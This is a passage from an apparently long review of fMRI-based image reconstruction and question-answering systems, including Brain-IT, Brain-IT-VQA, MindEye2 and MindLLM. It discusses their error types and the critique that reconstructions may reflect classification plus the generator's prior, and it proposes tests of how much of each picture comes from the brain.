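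Refinement has the same trade-off in NEURONS++ as in MindEye2. For participant 1, it raises SSIM from 0.455 to 0.478 and PixCorr from 0.419 to 0.424, but lowers the CLIP score from 94.8% to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues report significance tests for their video results but not for photographs, so the smaller differences between NEURONS++ and MindEye2 are uncertain.

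## Which errors Brain-IT still makes

In Brain-IT's 1,000-way retrieval test, the correct pairing is not the best match for about 61% of participant 1's photographs. Some of these failures are mild, since the better match may be a very similar photograph. Live Science wrote that Brain-IT recreates images with "eerie accuracy", which may be a fair description of its best pictures.

Beliy and colleagues include a set of failure cases in the appendix to the Brain-IT paper. They say that in these cases the system gets either the content or the layout roughly right but misses the other. They also mention inaccurate fine details. They don't count how often each error occurs or trace it to a part of the system, so the causes suggested here are inferences from Brain-IT's design.

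### Wrong objects, wrong positions and wrong details

If the wrong object appears in the right place, the semantic branch is the most likely cause. For example, the low-level branch might correctly put a brown patch where a photograph shows a brown dog on a sofa. If the predicted CLIP tokens are closer to a cushion than to a dog, the generator will probably turn the patch into a cushion. The low-level branch could also contribute to the error. Beliy and colleagues observe that it often leads to accurate changes in content, so a badly shaped patch could presumably push ambiguous tokens towards the wrong object.

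If the right object appears in the wrong place, the low-level branch may have misjudged its position. The generator could also have moved it, because some layout is lost when the coarse picture becomes a finished one. The CLIP tokens also carry layout information, which may conflict with the coarse picture. If the tokens indicate a giraffe on the right and the coarse picture has a giraffe-shaped patch on the left, the generator might draw the animal in either place, or draw two.

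Fine details are hard for the low-level branch to capture because its pictures are only 112 by 112 pixels. A cat's face that fills a fifth of the picture's width is about 22 pixels wide, which leaves around four pixels for each eye. The CLIP tokens could describe the eyes more precisely, but only if the decoder predicted the tokens very accurately. Otherwise the generator has to fill in the eyes itself.

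Other researchers could investigate individual failures, because the public code saves the coarse picture, the generator's picture and the final refined picture separately. If the coarse picture contains a dog-shaped patch and the generator's picture contains a cushion, the error comes from the predicted tokens or the generator. Running the generator again with different starting noise would help separate these causes, because a cushion that appears every time probably comes from the predicted tokens.

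### Details added in the last step

The refinement step repaired a cat's eyes in the team's example. It passes the generator's picture through a standard SDXL model that Beliy and colleagues did not train on brain data, and it takes no further visual information from the voxels. In MindEye2, whose method Brain-IT follows here, a caption predicted from the scan guides the refinement. Even if Brain-IT uses a caption in the same way, a phrase such as "a cat on a bed" does not describe the shape of this cat's eyes. The repaired eyes therefore come from SDXL's generative prior, and their sharpness is not evidence that the scan contained them.

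Refinement can also hide uncertainty. Viewers can tell that the system did not recover a smeared face, but once refinement cleans it up, it looks like a successful reconstruction even if it belongs to the wrong person. Beliy and colleagues give no separate scores for how refinement affects Brain-IT's accuracy.

### Answering questions without drawing a picture

*Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the Weizmann group's next system, a version of Brain-IT that answers written questions about what a person saw instead of generating an image. VQA stands for visual question answering. Short answers to specific questions make it easier to tell which kinds of information the system can extract from a scan.

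Brain-IT-VQA builds on InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. InstructBLIP computes CLIP-type features from a picture, uses a small network called a Q-Former to select those relevant to the question, and passes the result to a language model. Brain-IT-VQA uses a scan instead of a picture. It predicts the image features from the 128 Brain Tokens and gives them to the Q-Former, and it also predicts inputs for the language model directly. The language model receives the average of the Q-Former's output and the directly predicted inputs, together with the question.

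Existing question sets were too broad to separate different kinds of error, so the team created NSD-VQA, with about 20 questions for each NSD photograph. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, listed the main objects in each photograph and their properties. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, checked the number of objects, and the team discarded counts that differed between the two models. The team then used templates to turn the lists into questions in 20 controlled categories, and limited how often any one answer could occur within a category.

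The table shows accuracy for some of these categories. The first two columns of figures give the model's accuracy without a scan, when it can only guess from the question, and its average accuracy with scans from the usual four participants. The last two columns compare the model with MindLLM, a 2025 system that also answers questions from scans but groups voxels by anatomy.

| Question | No scan | With scan, four participants | MindLLM, participant 1 | Brain-IT-VQA, participant 1 |
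|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors or outdoors? | 50.0% | 93.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Is there a person? | 47.8% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Is there an animal? | 52.6% | 89.6% | 85.9% | 90.3% |
| Which animal? | 7.7% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 60.9% |
| Which vehicle? | 28.9% | 70.7% | 56.1% | 72.3% |
| Which food? | 21.0% | 54.0% | 27.2% | 55.6% |
| What kind of location? | 2.5% | 60.2% | 43.6% | 61.7% |
| What is the person holding? | 0.0% | 58.9% | 40.7% | 63.6% |
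| Foreground or background? | 33.0% | 73.6% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| How many? | 41.9% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| What colour? | 41.8% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 48.2% |

The table omits questions about actions and poses because the paper's averages for them do not match its scores for individual participants. The paper gives an average of 66.4% for actions, but the four individual scores average 75.7%. For poses, it gives 53.6%, but the individual scores average 62.4%.

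### Object identity

Brain-IT-VQA is good at identifying the broad facts of a scene. It can nearly always tell whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, and it is right about 90% of the time about whether there is an animal, but it names the animal correctly only 62.3% of the time. A reconstruction with the same pattern of errors would show a convincing animal of the wrong species.

Beliy and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on open questions mainly to the larger number of possible answers. Accuracy alone therefore understates how much the scan helps with naming. The scan raises accuracy by 55 percentage points when the model has to name an animal, compared with 37 when it only has to say whether there is one, although the model still names the animal incorrectly more than a third of the time.

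The no-scan figures are probably too low, however. The team trained the model with scans and then tested it without them, so it had little chance to learn which answers are most common. It scored 0% on questions about what people were holding, whereas a model trained only on the questions would at least have learned to name a common object. Some of the gain attributed to the scan could therefore come from better guessing.

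### Position, number and colour

The position questions only cover whether an object is in the foreground or the background, so they do not test whether Brain-IT-VQA can tell left from right. The score of 73.6% may also be less impressive than it looks. Without a scan, the model scored 33.0%. If it did so by always choosing the same answer, always choosing the other would have scored 67.0%.

On counting questions, using the scan raises accuracy from 41.9% to 71.6%. However, the team added negative examples to these questions, so some are probably about objects that are not in the picture, and for those the system only needs to detect that the object is absent. The result therefore does not show how well it can tell three giraffes from four.

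Colour is the weakest result in the table, with the scan adding only 6 points to the model's score without it. Many objects have a usual colour, so a model can answer some of these questions from general knowledge if the question names the object. Two differences may explain why the gain is small even though Brain-IT has a clear lead on colour SSIM. Colour SSIM covers the whole picture, including large areas such as sky and grass, whereas the questions concern particular objects. Brain-IT-VQA also leaves out the low-level branch, which supplies much of the colour in Brain-IT's pictures.

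Some of the colour errors may come from the scoring rather than the decoder. An AI model wrote the reference answers, and the team's second check covered only the number and presence of objects. If the reference answer for a giraffe is "brown", the answer "tan" may count as wrong. The paper gives no NSD-VQA scores for a model given the actual photographs, so it is unclear how much higher a perfect decoder could score.

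MindLLM scores higher than Brain-IT-VQA by 3.6 points on position and 2.5 on number, and the two are level on colour. Both leads are about three times their sampling error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Brain-IT-VQA leads by much more on naming, by 28 points for food and 18 for locations, yet its overall lead is only 73.8% to 72.6%. Counting questions dominate that average. Judging from the margins of error, the test has about 5,000 of them and only about 80 on the type of food.

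### Answers from scans, reconstructions and photographs

The team also used VQA-v2, an older set of questions that people wrote about COCO photographs. For participant 1, Brain-IT-VQA answered 57.0% correctly, compared with 52.1% for MindLLM. InstructBLIP scored 52.8% when given Brain-IT's reconstructions and 72.3% when given the original photographs.

Answering questions directly from brain features scores about four points higher than answering them from a reconstructed image. One possible reason is that reconstruction discards uncertainty. If the scan leaves it unclear whether an animal is a dog or a cat, the image will still show one or the other. Training may also explain part of the difference, because the team tuned Brain-IT-VQA to answer questions from imperfect brain features but used InstructBLIP on the reconstructions.

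InstructBLIP is wrong more than a quarter of the time even with the original photographs, so the decoder does not cause every error. The dataset may also contribute. *MindVLM* (2026) explains that NSD used cropped COCO photographs, so some objects in COCO's captions are outside the part that participants saw. VQA-v2 probably has the same problem, but NSD-VQA should avoid it because its questions are based on the NSD images.

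Cropping also affects caption scores, because a caption that correctly describes the cropped picture can lose points for omitting something outside it. Brain-IT-VQA beats earlier systems at captioning. For participant 1, it scores 24.8 on METEOR, which measures how closely a generated caption matches human ones, while MindLLM scores 19.5.

### Which brain regions the answers depend on

Beliy and colleagues used the questions to estimate how much each of the 128 voxel clusters contributes to each kind of answer. Removing one cluster at a time would underestimate its role, since other clusters carry similar information. The team instead removed random sets of clusters in 10,000 trials, measured accuracy on 200 test photographs each time, and fitted a linear model:

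accuracy ≈ b + Σ βₖ·mₖ

Here mₖ is 1 if cluster k is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is a constant. The coefficient βₖ estimates how much cluster k adds to accuracy, averaged over many combinations of the other clusters. The team fit the coefficients with ridge regression.

For participant 1, questions about vehicles and about what someone is holding depended on a few concentrated areas. Questions about animals depended on more distributed areas. Questions about food depended on a wider stretch of the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, where other researchers have found responses to food. Different parts of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, seemed to contribute to questions about locations and actions.

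These patterns do not explain which questions are hard. Questions about holding and vehicles both depend on concentrated brain areas, but accuracy is 58.9% for holding and 70.7% for vehicles. When the team analysed whole brain regions instead of clusters, the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies, ranked first for most kinds of question. They caution that this may only be because the area has many voxels. They present the analysis as a demonstration of the method, not as a map of what each region does, and expect it to be less reliable for participants with noisier scans.

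### Whether the scan or the image features are to blame

The Brain-IT paper suggests that the remaining errors may occur because the scan does not contain the missing information or because the image features that the system predicts are unsuitable.

Noise in the scan certainly matters, since MindEye gets a higher PixCorr from averaged scans than from single ones. Suppose S is the variance due to the photograph and N is the variance due to noise in one showing. Averaging the responses to n showings, as *Exploring The Visual Feature Space for Multimodal Neural Decoding* (2025) describes, then gives:

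share of variance due to the photograph = S / (S + N/n)

If S and N are equal, the share is 50% after one showing, 75% after three and 91% after ten. This assumes that the brain responds to a photograph the same way each time. Beliy and colleagues acknowledge that responses may drift over time and that earlier pictures may affect later responses.

Differences between people also suggest that the signal limits accuracy. Brain-IT-VQA names animals correctly 70.9% of the time for participant 5 but 58% to 61% for the other three, although all four saw the same test photographs and the model shares most of its weights across participants. Noisier training scans could also make a participant's voxel embeddings less accurate, so the test scans may not explain the whole gap.

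But the scans contain more information than the current systems extract. MindLLM is better at questions about number and position, and Brain-IT-VQA is better at naming, so neither has reached the limit of the data on every kind of question. MindLLM's advantage is weaker evidence for this if it comes from better guesses about common answers. When Brain-IT-VQA is trained without additional photographs and predicted scans, its accuracy on VQA-v2 falls from 57.0% to 53.2%, although the test scans and the type of features stay the same. A shortage of training data is therefore a third explanation for the errors, alongside the two in the Brain-IT paper.

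The evidence that the image features cause these errors is mixed. MindEye2's generator made near-copies of images from their CLIP tokens, so the tokens can represent far more than Brain-IT recovers, and the difficulty is in predicting them from a scan. Other features might be easier to predict, or at least make mistakes easier to find. In *One Question at a Time*, Cammarota, Ferrante and Toschi added an intermediate step to Brain-Diffuser that represents a picture as answers to 214 yes-or-no questions. If a reconstruction shows the wrong object, researchers can check whether the system had already given a wrong answer before generating the image. In *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations*, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead train a system end to end from brain activity to image and study how different brain areas influence each denoising step.

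Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If Brain-IT's errors fell steadily as researchers averaged scans from more showings of each photograph, noise would be a major cause. If a decoder with different features made fewer errors on the same scans and training data, the original features would be part of the cause. To test the low-level branch, researchers could start its search for a coarse picture from a photograph's true VGG features. Any errors in that picture would come from the features or the search, since no scan is involved.

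Researchers could use existing systems to test whether the scans contain colour information that Brain-IT-VQA's features miss. They could run InstructBLIP on the NSD-VQA colour questions three times, using the original photographs, Brain-IT's coarse pictures and its finished ones. If InstructBLIP gave clearly better answers with the coarse pictures than Brain-IT-VQA does, the scans must contain such information. A poor result would not rule it out, because a better decoder might still find it in the same scans.

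## How much of the picture comes from the brain

Even a reconstruction that matches the photograph may contain little information from the scan. The decoder may have identified only the kind of scene, and the generator may have filled in typical details that happen to be right. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024; published in *Neural Networks*, 2025), from Yukiyasu Kamitani's group at Kyoto University, develops this objection in detail. It argues that the realistic pictures from recent systems are largely "a combination of classification and hallucination".

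Suppose a decoder can only choose among 40 labels, one of which is "giraffe", and someone in the scanner looks at two giraffes on grass. The decoder picks "giraffe", and the generator draws giraffes on grass under a pale sky because most photographs of giraffes look like that. The result resembles the original, even in details the decoder didn't provide, such as the grass. If the person had looked at a giraffe sculpture in a hotel lobby, the system would have drawn much the same scene. If they had looked at a plain red cross, the decoder would still have had to pick a label, perhaps "airplane", and the generator would have drawn a realistic airplane.

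Such a decoder would do very well on two-way identification, because most alternatives are easy to rule out. By Shirakawa and colleagues' formula, a decoder that only told two equally large categories apart, and guessed within each, could score 75%. With 40 such categories it could score 98.75%, higher than the CLIP score of any system in the Brain-IT paper's comparison.

### How closely NSD's test photographs resemble its training photographs

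The number 40 comes from NSD. Shirakawa and colleagues computed CLIP text embeddings for the dataset's photographs and plotted them on a map that places similar embeddings close together. The photographs fell into about 40 clusters, and a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe most of them. Test and training photographs shared these clusters.

The group also used DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look to people, to find the training photographs most similar to each test photograph. The best matches often had a similar layout as well as the same subject, so a decoder could get some of the layout right by reproducing a typical arrangement from its training data.

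Limited variety in the training pictures also restricts what a decoder can predict. For ridge regression, which the Osaka system and Brain-Diffuser use, the researchers show that the predicted features for a new scan are always a weighted sum of the features of the N training photographs:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N·y_N

Here yᵢ is the feature list of training photograph i, and the weight mᵢ depends on how the new scan relates to the training scans. For example, the features might be just three numbers, for tall animals, water and kitchens. If every training photograph shows either giraffes (1, 0, 0) or boats (0, 1, 0), every weighted sum has a zero in third place, so the decoder can't predict a kitchen, whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". They think neural networks may be even more prone to it than linear models, because the networks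 adapt more flexibly to the training data.

Their simulations suggest that training on more varied pictures would help. A linear decoder never identified a new cluster when the simulated training data contained few clusters, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as well as familiar ones, even though the amount of training data stayed the same. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. A dataset therefore needs enough variety to cover the dimensions along which pictures differ, but it doesn't need to contain every kind of picture.

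### What happened with unfamiliar pictures

Shirakawa and colleagues tested the Osaka system and Brain-Diffuser on Deeprecon, a dataset that Kamitani's group had collected for its 2019 reconstruction method. Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs, test photographs from other object categories, and artificial test images such as simple geometric shapes. Both diffusion-based systems need captions for training, so the researchers paid online workers to write five for each training photograph.

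On NSD, Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content, and the Osaka system captured the content. On Deeprecon, both produced realistic but much less faithful pictures. They turned even plain geometric shapes into realistic images that looked little like the originals. The 2019 method, which searches for a picture whose VGG features match those predicted from the scan, gave recognisable results on both datasets.

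This comparison covers only one participant from each dataset, and the evidence for the drop in quality is a set of example pictures, not scores. Deeprecon also has about 8,000 scans per person, compared with up to 30,000 in NSD, so the diffusion-based systems had less training data. But the 2019 method had the same scans and still reproduced the shapes, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the drop. The group was also testing its own method against competitors on its own dataset, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

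The researchers also held out one NSD cluster at a time. For example, they removed all the skiing photographs from the training data, then predicted CLIP features from scans of people looking at skiing photographs. In a control test, they removed the same number of photographs without excluding any cluster. They checked which of the 40 clusters each prediction was closest to, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Accuracy for held-out clusters was often 0%. Two-way identification still often stayed above 50%, probably because a prediction that resembles surfing photographs is closer to a photograph of a skier than to one of a kitchen.

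In a stricter test within familiar categories, the predicted features had to be closer to the right test photograph than to any of participant 1's 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features almost never passed, while the VGG features of the 2019 method passed moderately often. The CLIP features may still contain information about the particular picture, because the test is very hard: chance is about 0.01%, and regression pulls predictions towards the training photographs.

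### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

Shirakawa and colleagues also produced convincing pictures from scans that contained no information about the photographs. They shuffled each voxel's responses in the test scans among the photographs, independently of the other voxels. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but the pattern across voxels no longer matched any picture. They then ran the Osaka system on these scans, generated five pictures for each photograph and kept the one most similar to the original. Some of these resembled the originals quite well.

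They chose this procedure because Takagi and Nishimoto had selected the example pictures in their first paper the same way. Their follow-up instead showed three pictures chosen at random from five. The shuffling test is a strong argument against judging a system by selected examples, but a weaker one against relying on average scores. Takagi and Nishimoto's average scores covered all five pictures and were well above chance, so the real scans must have contributed something.

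*Phantom Evidence* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to explain why a realistic picture is weak evidence. Let T mean that the picture contains information about the particular thing the person saw, and C that it passes some test. Then:

odds of T after passing = [p(C | T) / p(C | not T)] × odds of T before

A diffusion model produces realistic images whether or not the reconstruction is genuine, so genuine and spurious reconstructions are about equally likely to pass a test of realism, and passing it shouldn't change a reader's confidence. If the test is to pick the right photograph from 100, the paper's example gives a genuine reconstruction a 90% chance of passing and a spurious one a 1% chance. Passing is then 90 times as likely for a genuine reconstruction, so a reader who started at even odds should end up about 99% sure that the reconstruction is genuine.

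The 1% holds only if the 100 candidates are hard to tell apart. A decoder that recognised 40 categories and guessed within them would pick the right photograph up to 40% of the time, because it could get about one right in each category. The ratio would be little more than 2. If all 100 photographs showed giraffes, knowing the category would not help.

### How far the objection reaches Brain-IT

Brain-IT uses NSD's standard split, so its test photographs have the same close matches in the training set. It may have more of them than the systems in the Kyoto study, because it trains on the photographs shown to all eight participants plus 120,000 others from COCO. Beliy and colleagues also train the generator further on NSD photographs, which could make it more likely to produce typical COCO scenes. They suggest that Brain-IT could be useful for other datasets because it can adapt to new people,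 but in their preprint they test it only on NSD, and the abstract of the ICLR version mentions no other dataset.

Brain-IT's low-level branch works much like the Kyoto group's 2019 method, but it uses an untrained network instead of a generator trained on photographs, which counts partly in Brain-IT's favour. Shirakawa and colleagues also tested how well a search can recover a photograph from its true VGG features. With an untrained network as the prior, they got reasonable results from layers as deep as the 13th of 19. Features of this kind can therefore represent unfamiliar pictures, if the decoder predicts them correctly.

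When someone views an unfamiliar image, Brain-IT's coarse picture may also contain typical details that the scan did not supply. The decoder learned to predict VGG features from scans of people viewing COCO-style scenes, so it may have learned that scans with a giraffe-like pattern go with tan shapes above green ground.

PixCorr, a layout score, offers a rough check on whether Brain-IT is simply reproducing the nearest training photograph. In the NeuroPictor team's test, the training photographs most similar to each test photograph averaged 0.133 for participant 1. Brain-IT averages 0.386, so it is doing more than that. However, the NeuroPictor team's search seems to have favoured content over layout, so a different training photograph might score higher. A blend of several similar photographs could also score higher than any one of them, because blur tends to raise PixCorr.

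Brain-IT's 1,000-way retrieval score is stronger evidence against simple classification. A decoder that sorted the 1,000 test photographs perfectly into 40 categories, then guessed within each, would get about one right per category, or 4% overall, whatever the categories' sizes. Brain-IT scores 39.3% for participant 1, and such a decoder would need about 393 categories to match that. MindEye2's 23.8% is also far above 4%, so both systems must recover more than which of 40 broad categories a photograph belongs to.

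Scotti and colleagues made a similar point before the Kyoto paper appeared. They reported that the original MindEye could find the exact photograph among very similar candidates, and concluded that its predicted embeddings keep fine-grained information about the particular picture. This is good evidence against the claim that decoders only recognise categories. But the candidates came from familiar kinds of scene, so the result doesn't address the claim that the systems fail on unfamiliar ones. Retrieval also tests the embedding rather than the final image, and the generator can add details that the embedding does not support.

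### When a whole type of picture is missing

Kim and colleagues' experiment with missing types of photograph is the closest existing test of Brain-IT on unfamiliar content. They built on the Kyoto group's hold-out test but removed photographs by COCO's labels instead of by cluster, and covered all 12 of COCO's broad types. The table gives averages over these types and the usual four participants, without predicted scans. The last two columns show how often an object detector found any object of the right broad type in the reconstruction.

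| System | CLIP, type included | CLIP, type missing | Right broad type found, type included | Right broad type found, type missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 58.4% | 18.9% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 66.2% | 24.2% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 67.2% | 49.0% |

Brain-IT keeps 73% of its original score for finding the right broad type, while MindEye2 keeps 37% and Brain-Diffuser 32%. The objection therefore seems to apply less to Brain-IT than to the earlier systems, though it still partly applies. The CLIP scores barely reflect the problem. Brain-IT's falls by only about three points, although the system now misses the right type of object about half the time. Kim and colleagues found that scores for layout changed far less than scores for content. Removing the same number of other photographs barely lowered the scores, so the losses come from the missing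 type.

Brain-IT still trained on other participants' scans of the missing type, which gave it some help in this test. All the photographs also came from COCO, so even an animal that was new to the decoder appeared in a familiar kind of scene. A plain cross or an abstract pattern would differ much more from the training photographs. The researchers left out the extra photographs that Brain-IT usually trains on. Including them would probably have improved the results, but the missing type would then no longer have been new to the decoder.

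### Changing the scan to see what changes in the picture

Another way to find out what comes from the brain is to alter the scan. The NEURONS++ paper lists "unverified neural grounding" among the main problems in the field, meaning that nobody has checked whether a plausible picture reflects brain activity or the generator's prior. It reports three kinds of test: changing scans by graded amounts, removing the activity of particular brain regions, and amplifying that activity.

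Wang and colleagues report that the decoded content shifted in the expected direction as they changed the scan, a result they describe as qualitative. They also report that amplifying a region could alter what the picture showed. Removing regions that were relevant to what the person saw affected the image features that the system predicts. They measured this effect in the predicted features, not the finished pictures, so it does not show how much the generator adds afterwards.

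These tests rule out a system that ignores the scan entirely. They are less useful against the Kyoto group's objection, because a decoder that only recognised categories could also pass them. If researchers removed the activity of face-selective areas, such a decoder would stop choosing "person", and faces would disappear from its pictures. The NeuroPictor team's V1 experiment is more informative about layout. Replacing V1 activity with another person's lowered PixCorr far more than the CLIP score, so some of the layout depends on the early visual cortex. Beliy and colleagues report no such test for Brain-IT's pictures.

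A better test would change the particular picture while keeping the category the same. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a measure that compares results from real scans with results from uninformative ones, including a comparison within the same category. They present it as a diagnostic that still needs validation. A simple version for Brain-IT could be:

share specific to the picture = (own score − swapped score) / own score

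The own score is the PixCorr between a photograph and the image reconstructed from its scan. For the swapped score, researchers would reconstruct an image from the scan of a different photograph in the same category, but still compare it with the original photograph. Suppose the original shows two giraffes on the left, and its own scan gives 0.40, while the scan of a photograph with one giraffe on the right gives 0.10. Then 75% of the score depends on this particular photograph, and the other 25% comes from what giraffe photographs have in common. If both scans gave 0.40, the system would have recovered nothing beyond the category, even if its reconstructions looked good.

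### Decoding across datasets

Some researchers have begun to train on many datasets at once, which would reduce the problem of limited variety. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) trained one model on eight collections of scans, with about 163,000 different pictures and video clips. The model retrieves images instead of reconstructing them. It predicts a CLIP embedding from a scan and ranks the candidate images by how well they match it. The training and test sets exclude pictures that are too similar to each other, which deals with one of the Kyoto group's complaints about NSD.

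The table's second column shows how often the model ranked the right picture or clip in its top ten out of all the candidates from seven datasets, where chance is 0.08%. The last column shows the relative improvement in accuracy on each dataset as the researchers added more of the other datasets to the training data. For this column, they trained separate models without any data from the dataset being tested.

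| Dataset | Right answer in top ten | Relative gain when the dataset was left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD Moments (short videos) | 38.1% | 69.0% |
| NSD | 21.7% | 92.1% |
| THINGS | 8.7% | 25.3% |
| Generic Object Decoding | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| BOLD5000 | 6.6% | 60.9% |
| Deeprecon | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Natural Object Dataset | 0.3% | 32.0% |

The gains suggest that a decoder can learn something about vision that carries over to new people, scanners and pictures. These gains are relative, though, so a gain of 92.1% could mean going from 1% to just under 2%. Adding datasets also added scans, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that the accuracy in the second column may partly reflect recognising which dataset a scan came from, since that alone rules out most candidates.

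NSD's score is nearly four times Deeprecon's. We would expect a gap like this if familiar categories make NSD easier, but NSD also has far more scans per person, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation. These results don't test Brain-IT directly, and a model that can pick the right picture from a set may still be unable to reconstruct it.

### Imagined pictures

Imagined images are a harder test of how much a system gets from the brain than seen ones. The signal is weaker, and Zhang and colleagues explain that imagining and seeing an image produce similar brain activity for its content but much less similar activity for the position of its details.

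In the NSD-Imagery benchmark, participants memorised pictures before the session and later imagined them when they saw a cue. Researchers trained existing decoders on NSD's scans of people looking at photographs, applied them to the new scans, and compared the reconstructions with the memorised pictures. In some trials, participants instead imagined a concept from a single word, so there was no correct picture to compare with. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the studies they reviewed, every imagery reconstruction scored against an image involved a picture the person had seen before. None of this work has therefore shown that a system can reconstruct something a person made up.

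Part of the drop occurs even when people look at the pictures instead of imagining them. On the benchmark's viewing trials, the decoders generally scored lower than on NSD's usual test photographs. *NSD-Imagery* lists several possible reasons, including a different task in the scanner, a different number of repetitions and a method for estimating brain responses that may work less well on small datasets. The pictures' unfamiliarity could be another reason, but there are too many other differences to tell from the benchmark how much it matters.

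Scores fall further when people imagine the pictures. Zhang and colleagues compared published results for five decoders, using how often human raters matched a reconstruction to the right picture. Scores dropped by 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points from seen to imagined pictures, and the ranking of the systems changed. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a warning sign rather than a controlled comparison. *MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that some modern decoders handle imagined pictures quite well while others fail, and that the best scores on seen pictures don't guarantee the best on imagined ones.

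A team that includes MindEye's Paul Scotti designed MIRAGE for this task. It uses a linear decoder and guides its diffusion model with text features as well as image features for both layout and content. It has the best results on NSD-Imagery by both feature-based scores and human ratings. Kneeland and colleagues conclude that a system with the right design can learn to decode mental images from scans of people looking at pictures, and they are optimistic about future progress. This is also a reply to the Kyoto group, since a decoder trained on NSD can evidently work on a different mental state, though it doesn't show that the decoder can handle any kind of picture.

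The Brain-IT preprint has no results for imagined pictures, and the system might do worse on them than its scores on seen pictures suggest. MIRAGE worked best with image features that have relatively few dimensions, whereas Brain-IT predicts 256 CLIP tokens of 1,664 numbers each, or about 426,000 numbers in total. Brain-IT's low-level branch also depends on detailed information about position, the part of the signal that imagery reproduces least well. On the other hand, Brain-IT combines features for layout and content, as MIRAGE does.

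### Tests that would settle the matter for Brain-IT

The most direct test would be to adapt Brain-IT to Deeprecon and reconstruct its geometric shapes. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* provides another option, NSD-synthetic. Kay, Cichy and colleagues scanned people looking at synthetic images because the photographs in datasets such as NSD are too alike for strict tests on unfamiliar pictures. The roadmap in Brain-IT's public code includes support for new datasets.

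Researchers should score the coarse picture and the finished one separately in such a test. If a person views a red cross, and the coarse picture shows a red cross but the finished one shows a red signpost, the decoder has recovered the shape and the generator has added the wrong content. Brain-IT would then be an advance in reading layout from the brain, but its final stage would suit only familiar scenes. If the coarse picture already looks like a signpost, the objection applies to the decoder too.

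Using NSD, researchers could repeat Kim and colleagues' experiment but remove one type of picture from every participant's data, from the extra COCO photographs and from the data used to further train the generator. This would show whether Brain-IT's advantage over MindEye2 depends on training on other people's brain responses to that type of picture. Researchers could also swap scans between pictures of the same category to show how much of each reconstruction is specific to what the person saw. This would need no new training or scanning.

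An even easier check needs no brain data. For each test photograph, researchers could average the training photographs from the same cluster and calculate the PixCorr of that blurry average. If the averages scored close to the 0.438 of Brain-IT's coarse pictures, much of the apparent success with layout would reflect how people usually photograph giraffes, tennis players and airplanes.
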